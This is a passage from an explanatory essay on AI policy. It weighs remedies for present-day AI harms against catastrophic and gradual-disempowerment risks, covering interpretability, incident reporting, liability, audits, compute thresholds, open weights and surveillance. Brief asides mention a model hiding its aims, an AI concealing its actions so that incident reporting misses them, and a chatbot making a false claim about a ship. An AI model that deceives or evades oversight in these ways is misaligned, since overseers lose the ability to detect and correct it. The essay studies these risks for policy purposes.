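Nobody knows how early preventive effort would have to start. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", a point after which ordinary political processes could no longer rebuild the human skills and institutions that AI had displaced. Its position depends on how fast AI improves and how many decisions people have handed over, and the paper leaves locating it to future research. A threshold that nobody can locate is some reason for caution about replacing the last people who know how to do a job, but governments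 can't use it to decide how much to spend.

### Measures that help with both

Some precautions reduce both kinds of harm even if one never leads to the other. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the term "AI safety" should cover all work that reduces harm from AI, so that people judge each project on its merits and not by whether the harm is catastrophic. Some research already applies to both kinds of harm. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, might reveal whether a model takes an applicant's race into account and whether it is hiding its aims. Testers often can't tell either from the model's answers.

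Incident reporting could also help reduce both kinds of harm. American pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, which lets others learn from mistakes that killed nobody. A similar system for AI could collect reports of wrongful arrests and of cases like the chatbot that falsely claimed a Chinese ship was carrying weapons components. It would provide the missing counts of present-day harm and some early warning of larger failures. It would be much less useful against an AI that concealed what it was doing, because people might not notice the incidents they would need to report.

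Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, suits present-day harms well because a victim can sue and the company can pay. It works badly for catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that. At $10 million per life, that covers 10,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed ten million people would cost the company no more than one that killed 10,000. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, which would give companies a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. But a jury would have to decide how close an accident came to being a disaster, and even experts can't agree on such probabilities.

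Outside audits could cover both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, but only if somebody enforces them. Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits of hiring software. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits, partly because the law let employers decide whether it applied to them. *Policy myopia* warns that formal procedures for challenging AI decisions can backfire, because an institution that appears to listen to objections gains legitimacy, which it can use to hand more decisions to AI.

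### Where the remedies conflict

Lawmakers can base AI rules on the computing power used to train a system or on what the system is used for. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a threshold covers the most powerful models, but it would not have covered the risk-scoring model in the Dutch benefits scandal, which needed only a tiny fraction of that computing power. Rules based on use can cover any program that sorts job applicants, however simple, but they may miss a dangerous model that a laboratory has built and not yet released. A legislature can pass both kinds of rule, as the European Union did, though each one adds to the number of companies that will lobby against the law.

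The conflict over open weights is harder to avoid. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone run, study and alter the model. Independent researchers can then look for bias without asking permission, and smaller companies and poorer countries depend less on a few American firms. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model if it helps people make weapons. Keeping weights secret reduces that danger but leaves more power with the companies that own the best models, and concentrated power is one thing that could make a loss of human influence permanent. So people who fear catastrophe have reasons to disagree about open weights with one another, as well as with people who work on fairness.

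Privacy presents a similar choice. A company can look for would-be bioterrorists by monitoring what its users ask, but mass surveillance is one of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and a government could use the same records against its critics.

Regulators also have limited time. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with a network of agencies that track accumulating harm in areas such as finance and health. That makes sense if governments fund both. If they don't, an agency should probably first cut the work that prevents the least harm, such as elaborate reviews of low-stakes decisions, whichever kind of harm it addresses. The agency can't easily reassign inspectors from one kind of harm to the other, because someone who can audit hiring software seldom knows how to test whether a model could help someone design a virus.
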